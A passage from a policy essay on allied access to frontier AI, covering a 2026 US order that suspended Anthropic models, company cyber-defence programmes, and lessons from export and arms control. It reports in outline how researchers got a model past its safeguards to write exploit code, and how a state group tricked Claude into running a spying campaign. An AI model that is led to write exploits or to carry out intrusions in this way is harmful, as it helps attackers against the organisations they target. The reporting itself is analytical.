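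OpenAI has the most recent list of recipients. By November 2026 it had given advanced cybersecurity models to NATO's Communications and Information Agency, the EU's cybersecurity agency (ENISA), and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. Ukraine's digital ministry uses a related tool, Daybreak, to find and fix flaws in the software behind civilian infrastructure. OpenAI says these models are for "trusted defenders" doing "authorized security work", which makes the recipient's work a criterion as much as its country. But every recipient it names belongs to NATO or the EU, or is fighting Russia, so access probably still depends largely on alliances.

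The defensive work has produced results that outsiders can check. ENISA used the models to identify four flaws in software used across EU institutions, and developers published fixes for all four. Poland's cyber emergency team found six in the operating system of MikroTik's routers. A published fix protects everyone who installs it, including router owners in China and Russia, so helping an ally this way also helps its rivals. OpenAI also reported that NATO used up to 300 billion tokens a month (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write), but that figure measures activity and is weak evidence about security.

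Some of the NATO work is harder to classify as defence. Tucker (2026) reports in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* that NATO operators built and deployed AI agents with OpenAI's help in an exercise that month. OpenAI says the agents are for "cyber operations", a term that in military use includes attacks, and that the exercise emphasised human oversight. Practising attacks is a normal way to improve defences, but the people who practise them keep skills they could use in a real attack.

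### The countries in between

For a few months, the US government had its own list of allies in the tiers of the Biden administration's diffusion framework. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) count 18 close allies in the top tier. They note that the framework's critics included allies in the middle tier, and that the Trump administration put nothing in its place.

| Country | US diffusion framework (January 2025) | Meta's exception (by September 2025) | OpenAI's cyber access (November 2026) |
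|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany | Close ally | Named | Named |
| Britain | Close ally | Named | Not named |
| Poland | Middle tier | Only through NATO and the EU | Named |
| Ukraine | Middle tier | Not named | Named, for civilian infrastructure |
| Turkey | Middle tier | Only through NATO | Only through NATO |
| Israel | Middle tier | Not named | Not named |
| India | Middle tier | Not named | Not named |
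| UAE, Saudi Arabia | Middle tier | Not named | Not named |
| China | Nearly shut out | Not named | Not named |

A company may supply a country without announcing it, so "not named" doesn't mean the company refused. Even so, only France and Germany get the most favourable answer in every column. Poland has a mutual defence treaty with the United States and shares a border with Ukraine, yet the Biden administration ranked it below Ireland, which is neutral.

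Turkey is a hard case for using NATO membership to decide who counts as an ally. It is a full member that hosted the alliance's 2026 summit, and it benefits from whatever protects NATO's common networks. It has also weakened checks on power, and in 2025 its authorities jailed the mayor of Istanbul, the president's main rival. A company that judged governments by their institutions might well turn down Turkey's defence ministry, but if it helped protect NATO's networks, it would still be helping Turkey.

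Israel has competitive elections, strong courts and a very close military relationship with the United States, but it is not in NATO. Whether a company should help Israel's armed forces depends mainly on how much weight the company gives to their conduct in Gaza, including their use of AI to choose targets, and a list of alliance members can't settle that. India is a large democracy, but it looks doubtful as an ally if the test is formal alliance, because it has no defence treaty with the United States and buys many of its weapons from Russia. It should do better than several of Washington's closer partners if the test is the strength of a country's democratic institutions.

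The Gulf monarchies show what a government can get just by aligning with Washington. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the UAE secured a framework with the United States for a five-gigawatt AI campus by accepting American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, HUMAIN, follows a similar model. These deals concern chips and data centres, so they don't show that either country gets help with weapons. But the terms Woodward and Rogoyski describe cover China and export rules and include nothing about elections or courts, which shows that Washington judges a government mostly by whose side it is on.

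### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of one new model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had the strongest safeguards the company had ever used. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before the company could provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, 2026). The requirement applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. It also covered citizens of allied nations (SiliconANGLE, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*, 2026).

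Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, Americans included. Its older models stayed available. Woodward and Rogoyski note that companies and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy, and that customers who used the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time.

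The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence, but that it had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and a report it believed was the basis for the order. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was to ask the model to read some software and fix the flaws. Anthropic thought the order recalled a model used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow weakness, and that applying the same standard to every company would halt new releases across the industry.

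According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models, and every one could write the same demonstration, including Anthropic's much smaller Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7.

If those tests are right, the weakness gave a Chinese spy agency little or nothing it could not get from a Chinese model. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong interest in the result. It also reported that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong. The argument that the agency gained little applies only to Fable. By Anthropic's account, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, so there is a much stronger case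 for controlling who can use it.

### A rule about spies, applied to everyone

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a military intelligence regulation that lets Commerce tell a company it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk of its product reaching military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick warned of this risk in the letter, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

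In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had tricked Claude into running a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The group gained access to Claude even though Anthropic does not sell in China.

The regulation names particular countries, but Lutnick's order covered every foreigner. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to impose a worldwide requirement regardless of country or purpose. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. Spies can hide their nationality, so a ban on Chinese users alone would be easy to evade, which is a possible reason to cover all foreigners. But the order had the same weakness, because it placed no limit on Americans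 and a spy can pretend to be American as easily as French. Anthropic closed that gap by shutting down the models for everyone, which Lutnick hadn't asked it to do.

It is also doubtful that answering a question over the internet counts as an export. Commerce told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export as long as the technology stayed where it was. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department had none. The essay in the Harvard Law Review considers the department's best reply, that a rival can "distil" a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Its author compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer. That is possible but laborious, and the export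 rules do not treat it as a release of technology to foreigners. The comparison is more convincing as law than as policy, because Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have already copied some of its models' abilities by distillation.

The process was also unusual. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that none had needed to (S&P Global, 2026). Members of Congress had already written to the department on 18 June to warn that the precedent could affect developers and users throughout the industry, including inside the United States (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

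### Trusted partners, then everyone

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he allowed the organisations listed in an attachment to his letter to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic said that the approval covered American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. A French engineer working for one of them could therefore use Mythos 5, while France's cyber agency could not. Fable, the more heavily protected version, stayed under the order for four more days.

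OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the same day to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Mayer Brown quotes a developer, evidently OpenAI, as saying only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which had asked it to limit the release. OpenAI had received no order, so the government could shape a company's customer list by asking.

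On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day. By then it had trained a new filter that it said blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests. The approved American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, and Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on its international partners.

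The withdrawal came with conditions. Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity, and Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change", according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman's Reuters report on the letter. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models before release. Lutnick said the two weeks of talks had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). For an ally, access therefore depended on American interests, and no published rule explained how to keep it.

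### Ankara and London

NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after the withdrawal. In *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, Stanciuc (2026) wrote on 5 July, partly retelling a Politico report, that European governments had been asking for Mythos for some time and that the EU's institutions had openly demanded it. At first only a few countries, including Britain, were allowed to evaluate it. American agencies, including the National Security Agency, were testing it for cyber defence and espionage.

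Stanciuc expected the official summit to barely mention the issue, so the public evidence of a dispute consists of press reports and remarks by individual politicians. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, said that NATO needed to adapt to AI and that allies could use everything their adversaries could if they moved first. Woodward and Rogoyski report the French president's warning that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

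The allies had two separate complaints. The first was that Anthropic had limited Mythos to chosen partners before the government intervened, because it judged the model's capabilities dangerous. The second was that the government's June order, based on a judgement about foreigners, then took away even Fable, which anyone had been able to buy.

Britain's case, in September, was more surprising because the British AI Security Institute tests models for safety and had long worked with the companies. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute had, however, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

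Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and quotes an unnamed senior official as saying this "has been our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely.

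The official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. This makes sense if a model can break into networks, since a copy in London might leak. But during the weeks of delay, American agencies could search for flaws in British systems with a tool that British defenders did not have.

On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the government had worked with Washington and the companies to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The press called this a reversal of American policy, but Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. His speech, quoted at length in the Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, therefore doesn't establish that the institute received Mythos 5.1. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said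 that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

### Company choice and government choice

Between June and October, Washington limited whom American companies could supply, and the companies chose customers within that limit. Anthropic could refuse a government that Washington approved of, but it could not keep serving one that Washington had cut off. A developer that wants to judge foreign governments by their conduct can therefore still turn down an ally, but it can't promise any ally a reliable supply.

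There are good reasons for the government to hold this power. A company earns more by selling more widely, it can't see most of what intelligence agencies know about diversion, and its restraint does little if a competitor makes the sale. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a legal process that is transparent and based on technical facts. In June it complained that Lutnick's order met neither condition.

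That complaint also weakens the Pentagon's argument that elected officials should decide, which relies on voters, legislators and courts being able to check the decision. Here a cabinet secretary sent a confidential letter that the public could read only because Bloomberg published it four days later. The September request was even less visible. According to Bloomberg's earlier reporting, Anthropic gave the British institute no explanation for withholding Mythos 5.1, so outsiders can't tell whether the company or the White House made that choice, and can't hold either accountable for it.

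Supporters of the entente strategy have a different problem. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to share the benefits of AI with countries that join, but the June order treated a British nurse, a Ukrainian soldier and a Chinese intelligence officer alike. In the terms used for weapons, the order was an actor-relative rule based on citizenship, so a country's alliances and record in war made no difference. A coalition can survive two weeks of this, but it would be much harder to persuade members to give up their own options if the strongest member could exclude them at any time.

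### Building their own

The obvious response for an ally is to build a model that nobody else can switch off. Britain had similar ideas before the order. In April 2026 its technology secretary, Liz Kendall, called for greater "control" and "leverage" over AI and promised a plan for British AI hardware (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*). Narayan made a similar case in October, even as he announced that access had been restored (LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*).

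Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, because no assurance was fully credible. They think AI is a worse case because private companies with their own obligations control it.

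AI is also much harder to copy than a satellite network. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of the final training run for leading models has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020 and will pass $1 billion by 2027. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run these models, and all 50 top-ranked models come from them. The European Union plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 imported processors each, while a single American site, Colossus 2, already has about 550,000.

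Most national programmes depend on the United States in some other way. The Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, found that about 70% of the projects it surveyed had a foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those partners were American. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no country outside the two leaders is credibly on course to build an independent frontier model.

They recommend a more modest step, that a government run capable models on computers it controls. They put the cost at tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. These models would handle much routine defensive work, such as checking logs and reviewing code. Most would be open-weight, and the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese.

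British and American government testers assessed one of them, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, in July 2026. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. On a separate test of 41 flaws in a web browser's code, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the best closed models managed about 20 times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary customers.

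An ally that loses Claude could therefore fall back on a Chinese model that is weaker but still useful, and that Beijing can't switch off once the ally has downloaded it. This is nearly the opposite of what the June order was for. Relying on Chinese models also leaves the ally open to pressure from both China and the US. China could stop releasing its best weights, and there were reports in July that Washington was considering restricting access to Chinese open models. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of any weights they have lawfully obtained.

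Each country that builds a model will also have to choose its allies. The UAE accepted limits on working with China so that it could get American chips, but it has published the weights of its Falcon models, which engineers in China can download.

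## What export and arms control show about treating allies and rivals differently

Governments had decades of experience deciding which foreigners could have dangerous technology before they had to consider AI models. Some of their rules depend on the recipient's country. Others require officials to examine the recipient's behavior, and a few treaties ban a weapon for all members. The record of these rules shows how actor-relative and actor-neutral standards hold up over time, while company policies written since 2023 are still too new to show this.

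### Rules that depend on the country

In 1949 the United States and its Western European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. Its members later included Japan, Australia and nearly all of NATO. They kept common lists of arms, nuclear items and industrial goods, and any member could veto another member's request to sell a listed item to a communist country. CoCom had no treaty and relied on its members' agreement about who the enemy was. They disbanded it in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

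American rules for dual-use goods still depend heavily on the destination. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers them. An exporter looks up the product on a control list, which gives the reasons for restricting it, such as missile technology. The exporter then checks those reasons against a country chart to see whether the sale needs a licence. The rules also sort countries into groups, which determine the licence exceptions an exporter can use. Group A includes members of the international export control regimes. Group D contains countries that raise concerns about the spread of weapons or are under an American arms embargo.

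BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* lists Israel in both group A and group D, where it appears under the headings for nuclear, chemical and biological, and missile concerns. The US government therefore trusts Israel with some goods but is wary of selling it others. This system is more precise than the AI companies' lists of countries because it can treat the same country differently depending on the product.

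Military end-use rules require a licence for some goods that an ordinary Chinese or Russian company could once buy freely, if the exporter knows that the armed forces will use them. The rules apply only to a short list of countries, so an exporter who knows the same about a French buyer doesn't need a licence under them.

Separate State Department rules cover weapons and "defense services". An American provides a defense service by helping a foreigner design, develop or make a weapon, even if only with advice. This is the closest thing in existing law to a control on military uplift. After a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed in 1996, engineers from the satellite makers Loral and Hughes helped the Chinese investigate. A congressional committee later concluded that their advice could make Chinese missiles more reliable, and both companies paid millions of dollars to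 settle charges. Helping the Pentagon with a missile is not a defense service, because the customer isn't foreign, so American law controls uplift without treating the home state's weapons as a harm.

The State Department excuses a few allies from most of these licences. Canada has had an exemption for decades. The department cut it back in 1999, after finding that some companies had used Canada to pass American military goods to other countries, and restored most of it in 2001, once Canada had tightened its controls. In 2024 a similar exemption began for Britain and Australia, America's partners in the AUKUS defence pact, after the US government certified that their export controls were comparable to its own. It covers only approved companies and excludes a list of sensitive technologies. Being an ally was therefore necessary but not enough, though the extra conditions concerned how well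 each country guarded the technology, not how its armed forces would use it.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 tried to sort every country into one of three tiers, treating allies and rivals differently. About 120 countries faced a cap on imports of AI chips, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025). Officials would normally have approved licences for these countries and refused licences for China and other rivals, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The rule also put the weights of the most powerful closed models on the control list for the first time. BIS dropped the rule amid protests from industry and allies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), but formally rescinded it only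 on 19 November 2026, when it also took model weights off the list.

### One chip and four buyers

An advanced AI chip is a dual-use item because it can train a medical model or simulate a missile in flight. The table shows how American rules treat a buyer of such a chip in an allied, neutral, non-aligned or arms-embargoed state.

| Buyer | Before 2025 | Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | Since 19 November 2026 |
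|---|---|---|---|
| British company | No licence | Exempt | No licence |
| Swiss company | No licence | Licence likely, within a cap | No licence |
| Malaysian company | No licence | Licence likely, within a cap | Licence needed |
| Chinese company | Licence needed, usually refused | Usually refused | Licence needed, with some chips judged case by case |

Switzerland's neutrality has rarely counted against it. Malaysia is not a US enemy either, but the US Bureau of Industry and Security now requires licences for chip sales to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it fears that buyers will pass the chips on. A company with an American parent can still buy chips in Malaysia without a licence. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), about 40 countries already needed licences, and companies with Chinese parents needed them everywhere, so a Chinese group's London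 subsidiary would need a licence where a British company would not.

The new rule also applies to what a friendly buyer does with the chips. Anywhere in the world, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give companies from China, or from another country under an American arms embargo, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is roughly 2,500 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a design from 2022. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that exporters must find out who a data centre's customers are, and that if the centre won't say, BIS will presume the exporter knows it will exceed that limit. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that a data centre will need permission if it starts renting large amounts of capacity to Chinese companies, even years after the sale.

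Nationality still decides most of this, because the rule doesn't limit what the British army may do with its chips. But the rule does show that officials can attach conditions to a friendly buyer's later behaviour if they care enough about the outcome. They could do the same for wars by requiring a new licence when a customer's armed forces begin using the chips in an invasion.

Country lists also change for diplomatic reasons. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm at least half owned by them, then suspended the change within two months during trade talks with China. In July 2026 it improved the standing of the United Arab Emirates, and four months later it required licences for AI chips sent there, except in deals between approved entities. Miller & Chevalier conclude that officials have come to use export controls more as a tool of foreign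 policy and less as a response to security threats. A company that copied Washington's list would therefore adopt decisions made for diplomatic reasons as well as those based on security.

### Deemed exports

Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner, even inside the United States, counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Lawyers call this a deemed export. New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export* gives the example of infrared camera technology, which may count as exported to China if someone shares it with a Chinese national in the United States.

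The deemed export rule does not apply to foreigners who have become American citizens or permanent residents. BIS's *Deemed exports* explains that when somebody has two foreign citizenships, the later one normally counts, so an engineer who moved from Iran to Canada and took Canadian citizenship counts as Canadian. The arms rules are stricter. Boston College's *Key Definitions* notes that they count every citizenship a person has held, so the same engineer would still count as Iranian for missile technology. Abroad, a foreign firm may also need American permission before it shares controlled technology with an employee from a third country.

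The rules therefore use nationality to predict what someone will do with knowledge. Nationality is easy to check, and a foreign government can put pressure on a citizen whose family still lives there. But it is an unreliable guide to what any particular person will do. Sharing controlled knowledge with a Chinese dissident in California counts as sharing it with China, while an American who means to sell secrets to Beijing needs no licence to learn them. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models applied the same test to a commercial product.

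Deemed export rules cover source code but not the finished program that a computer runs, so a foreign student may use software even if a company can't show her its source code. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, BIS said in 2016 that seeing an item briefly need not count as a release of its technology. On that reasoning, an engineer who handles a model's weights probably receives the technology, even if a customer does not.

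### Rules that depend on conduct

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, requires governments to judge each sale of major conventional weapons. A government must refuse a sale if it knows the buyer would use the weapons for genocide, crimes against humanity or attacks on civilians. Otherwise it must assess, "in an objective and non-discriminatory manner", whether the buyer could use them to seriously violate humanitarian or human rights law. It must refuse if, after considering precautions, it still finds an "overriding risk".

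The Arms Trade Treaty does not exempt exports to allies, and its membership doesn't follow alliances. China joined in 2020. The United States signed in 2013 but never ratified the treaty, and President Trump renounced the signature in 2019. Russia never signed. Joining is therefore poor evidence that a country exports arms responsibly, and the major powers outside the treaty account for a large share of the trade.

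Britain's arms sales show how far the assessment can restrict exports to friendly countries. In 2019 the Court of Appeal ruled that ministers had acted unlawfully by licensing arms for Saudi Arabia without deciding whether its air strikes in Yemen had already broken humanitarian law. Ministers redid the assessment, concluded that any violations were isolated incidents, and resumed licensing the following year. In 2024 Britain suspended about 30 of its 350 arms licences for Israel, citing a clear risk of serious violations in Gaza. It kept supplying F-35 fighter parts to the international pool that also serves Israel, saying that stopping would ground allied aircraft. The High Court rejected a challenge to that exception in 2025.

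Britain's export test did restrict sales to a friendly country, but it was applied less strictly when an alliance was at stake. Its main weakness is that the government that wants the sale also does the assessment. OpenAI and Anthropic have the same conflict of interest when they judge their customers, and they lack the outside check that Britain had. A British court could order ministers to redo their assessment, but nobody outside OpenAI can order it to reassess a partner under principles it wrote for itself.

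The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in 1996, aims to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms and dual-use goods. Its founding document says that it is not "directed against any state or group of states", and Russia has been a member from the beginning. The members agree on lists of goods to control, but each decides for itself whether to license a sale. Changing the lists requires consensus, so Russia has had a say over what others should restrict even while waging a war of conquest in Ukraine. Since the full-scale invasion, Western governments have blamed Moscow for holding up changes, and some now coordinate new controls outside the arrangement.

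American law also sets conditions on the recipient's conduct. Section 502B of the Foreign Assistance Act bars security assistance to governments with a consistent pattern of gross human rights violations, unless the president finds extraordinary circumstances. The Leahy laws bar aid to a particular military unit if there is credible information that it has committed such violations, so an army can go on receiving aid while one of its battalions can't. They don't cover weapons that a government buys with its own money. Charles Blaha, who used to run the State Department office responsible for this vetting, said after leaving that Israel had received special treatment. A developer could copy the unit-by-unit approach more easily than a list of approved countries, for example by opening an account for a coast guard and refusing one to the same country's secret police.

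### Bans that bind every member

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the clearest rule in force that treats allies and rivals alike. Members promise never to develop or stockpile biological weapons, and never to transfer them to "any recipient whatsoever" or help any state to make them. The ban also depends on purpose, since it covers germs and toxins only in types and quantities that have no protective or peaceful justification. A laboratory may therefore grow anthrax to test a vaccine. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a similar structure, but it restricts trade in some dangerous chemicals with countries that haven't joined. Those countries can end the restrictions by joining.

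The biological treaty's worst failure involved the Soviet Union, one of its three official sponsors. Soon after signing it, the Soviet Union expanded its weapons work under a civilian front called Biopreparat. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The West had little proof of the programme until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

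The Biological Weapons Convention has never had inspectors, so the United States and the Soviet Union could not reassure each other. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. In 1991 he toured old American weapons sites and found no sign of a current programme, which did much to change his mind. The suspicion that drives a security dilemma therefore persisted even though the treaty set the same rules for both countries.

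Inspection has made the chemical ban stronger. International inspectors verified the destruction of all the stockpiles that members declared, more than 72,000 tonnes, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up the chemicals it had declared, but it used sarin again in 2017, according to investigators from the United Nations and the treaty's inspectorate. Still, Syria had to hide what it was doing, and few governments were willing to defend it in principle. Even when a rule that applies to every country alike fails to prevent a violation, the violator can't argue that it is one of the trustworthy countries.

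Both bans were also easier to achieve than a ban on missiles would be. When President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, his advisers doubted they had much military value, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Governments find it harder to give up weapons they expect to need. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it so they could use mines against a Russian invasion. A developer that refused to help any state with conventional weapons would face the same pressure from any democracy with a dangerous neighbour.

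### Why the nuclear treaty is a mixed case

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allows states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 to keep nuclear weapons for the time being, and requires every other member to do without them and accept inspections. The treaty favors nuclear powers over other members, but it doesn't distinguish between allies and rivals. The United States, Britain and France have the same status as Russia and China, and Germany has the same duties as Iran.

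The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars nuclear powers from giving a nuclear weapon to "any recipient whatsoever", the same words the biological weapons treaty uses. But its ban on helping a country make one covers only countries that the treaty doesn't recognize as nuclear powers. The United States can therefore lawfully help Britain with warheads, as it has since 1958. The treaty would also allow it to help China, but American law forbids that.

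Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without the bomb accepted stricter rules than the nuclear powers in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that those powers would negotiate towards disarmament. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there would be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, but there are nine today. The treaty doesn't fully explain this, because American promises to defend allies such as Germany and Japan also gave them less reason to build their own nuclear weapons.

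India's case shows that alliances can still affect nuclear export rules. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 1974 it tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their rules. In 2008, when Washington wanted India as a partner, the group exempted it from the ban on nuclear trade with countries that refuse full inspections. Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons and hasn't joined the treaty, got no exemption.

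Belfield proposes adapting the treaty's bargain to AI. Under his "Secure Chips Agreement", a country could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of powerful models. The agreement would begin with a registry that gave every chip an identity, then add custody records and random audits. A rival that passed inspection could in principle get the chips. The proposal covers how countries develop AI, though, so a government could pass every audit and still use the chips to plan a war.

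### Friends who became enemies

In the 1970s the Shah of Iran was one of Washington's closest partners in the Middle East. He bought 80 F-14 Tomcats, then the US Navy's newest fighter, and hundreds of long-range Phoenix missiles. Iran had received 79 of the jets when revolutionaries overthrew him in 1979, and the new government took American diplomats hostage that November. Iran flew the F-14s throughout its war with Iraq in the 1980s. It was still trying to get spare parts after the US Navy retired its own F-14s in 2006. After reports that buyers acting for Iran had exploited the Pentagon's surplus sales, Congress banned the sale of F-14 parts in 2008. Israel said it destroyed some of the jets on the ground in June 2025.

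The embargo cut off Iran's regular supply of parts and American technicians, so Iran could keep only some of its aircraft flying and had to strip others for parts. The seller therefore kept some control, but that control took years to matter, and in the meantime the sale harmed Iran's adversaries.

In the 1980s the United States leaned towards Iraq in its war with Iran, and the Commerce Department licensed shipments of anthrax and botulism bacteria from an American microbe collection to Iraqi institutions. United Nations inspectors later linked one of the anthrax strains to Iraq's biological weapons program. Iraq was already using chemical weapons against Iranian troops, so American officials would have had less to regret if they had asked about its conduct.

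Official lists record such reversals. A 2001 copy of *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740, Country Groups* on cr.yp.to shows Russia with two marks in the favourable group A, but Russia is now under all five headings of group D. BIS moved Venezuela from a favourable group to one of national security concern long after relations had soured (Federal Register, 2019). In the other direction, BIS took Cambodia off its arms embargo list in February 2026. Weapons designs can stay in use for well over 25 years, so a company that gives an ally lasting help has to consider who might govern that country in 2050.

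### Diversion and foreign availability

Companies in allied countries can supply a rival even when no government has changed. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines with controls from Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms maker. The machines could shape quieter submarine propellers. Japan and Norway both belonged to CoCom, which restricted exports to the Soviet bloc, and the companies had concealed what they were selling. American officials were furious when the sale became public in 1987, although some analysts thought that Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived.

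Strict US controls on selling AI chips to China have repeated the problem on a larger scale, turning China's neighbours into its suppliers within about three years. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the top chip importers as Washington cut off China. Some of the chips probably went on to China, but Chinese companies could more simply rent time on chips that stayed in Malaysia. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had previously advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already covered these arrangements, a claim Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

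Enforcement catches some sales to disguised military customers. Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software, admitted in July 2025 to 61 export-control violations, with penalties and forfeitures of $140 million. Its customer was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security said that Cadence had reason to know this. Such cases show that a seller can miss or ignore a military customer behind an ordinary company name, but they don't show how many of these sales go undetected.

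Controls can also push buyers towards foreign suppliers. In 1999 the United States began controlling exports of commercial satellites as weapons, partly because of the Loral and Hughes affair. European manufacturers took business from American ones and advertised satellites with no American parts, and Congress reversed most of the policy in 2013. American controls on encryption failed faster. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, and the United States dropped most of the restrictions the next year.

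Encryption is the more useful precedent for AI models because it was software. In 1995 MIT Press printed the source code of PGP, an email encryption program, as a book, which anyone could legally mail abroad. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program. An embargo on fighter aircraft can work slowly because the aircraft need factories, pilots and parts, but one leaked copy of a program was enough to get around export controls.

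### What carries over to AI models

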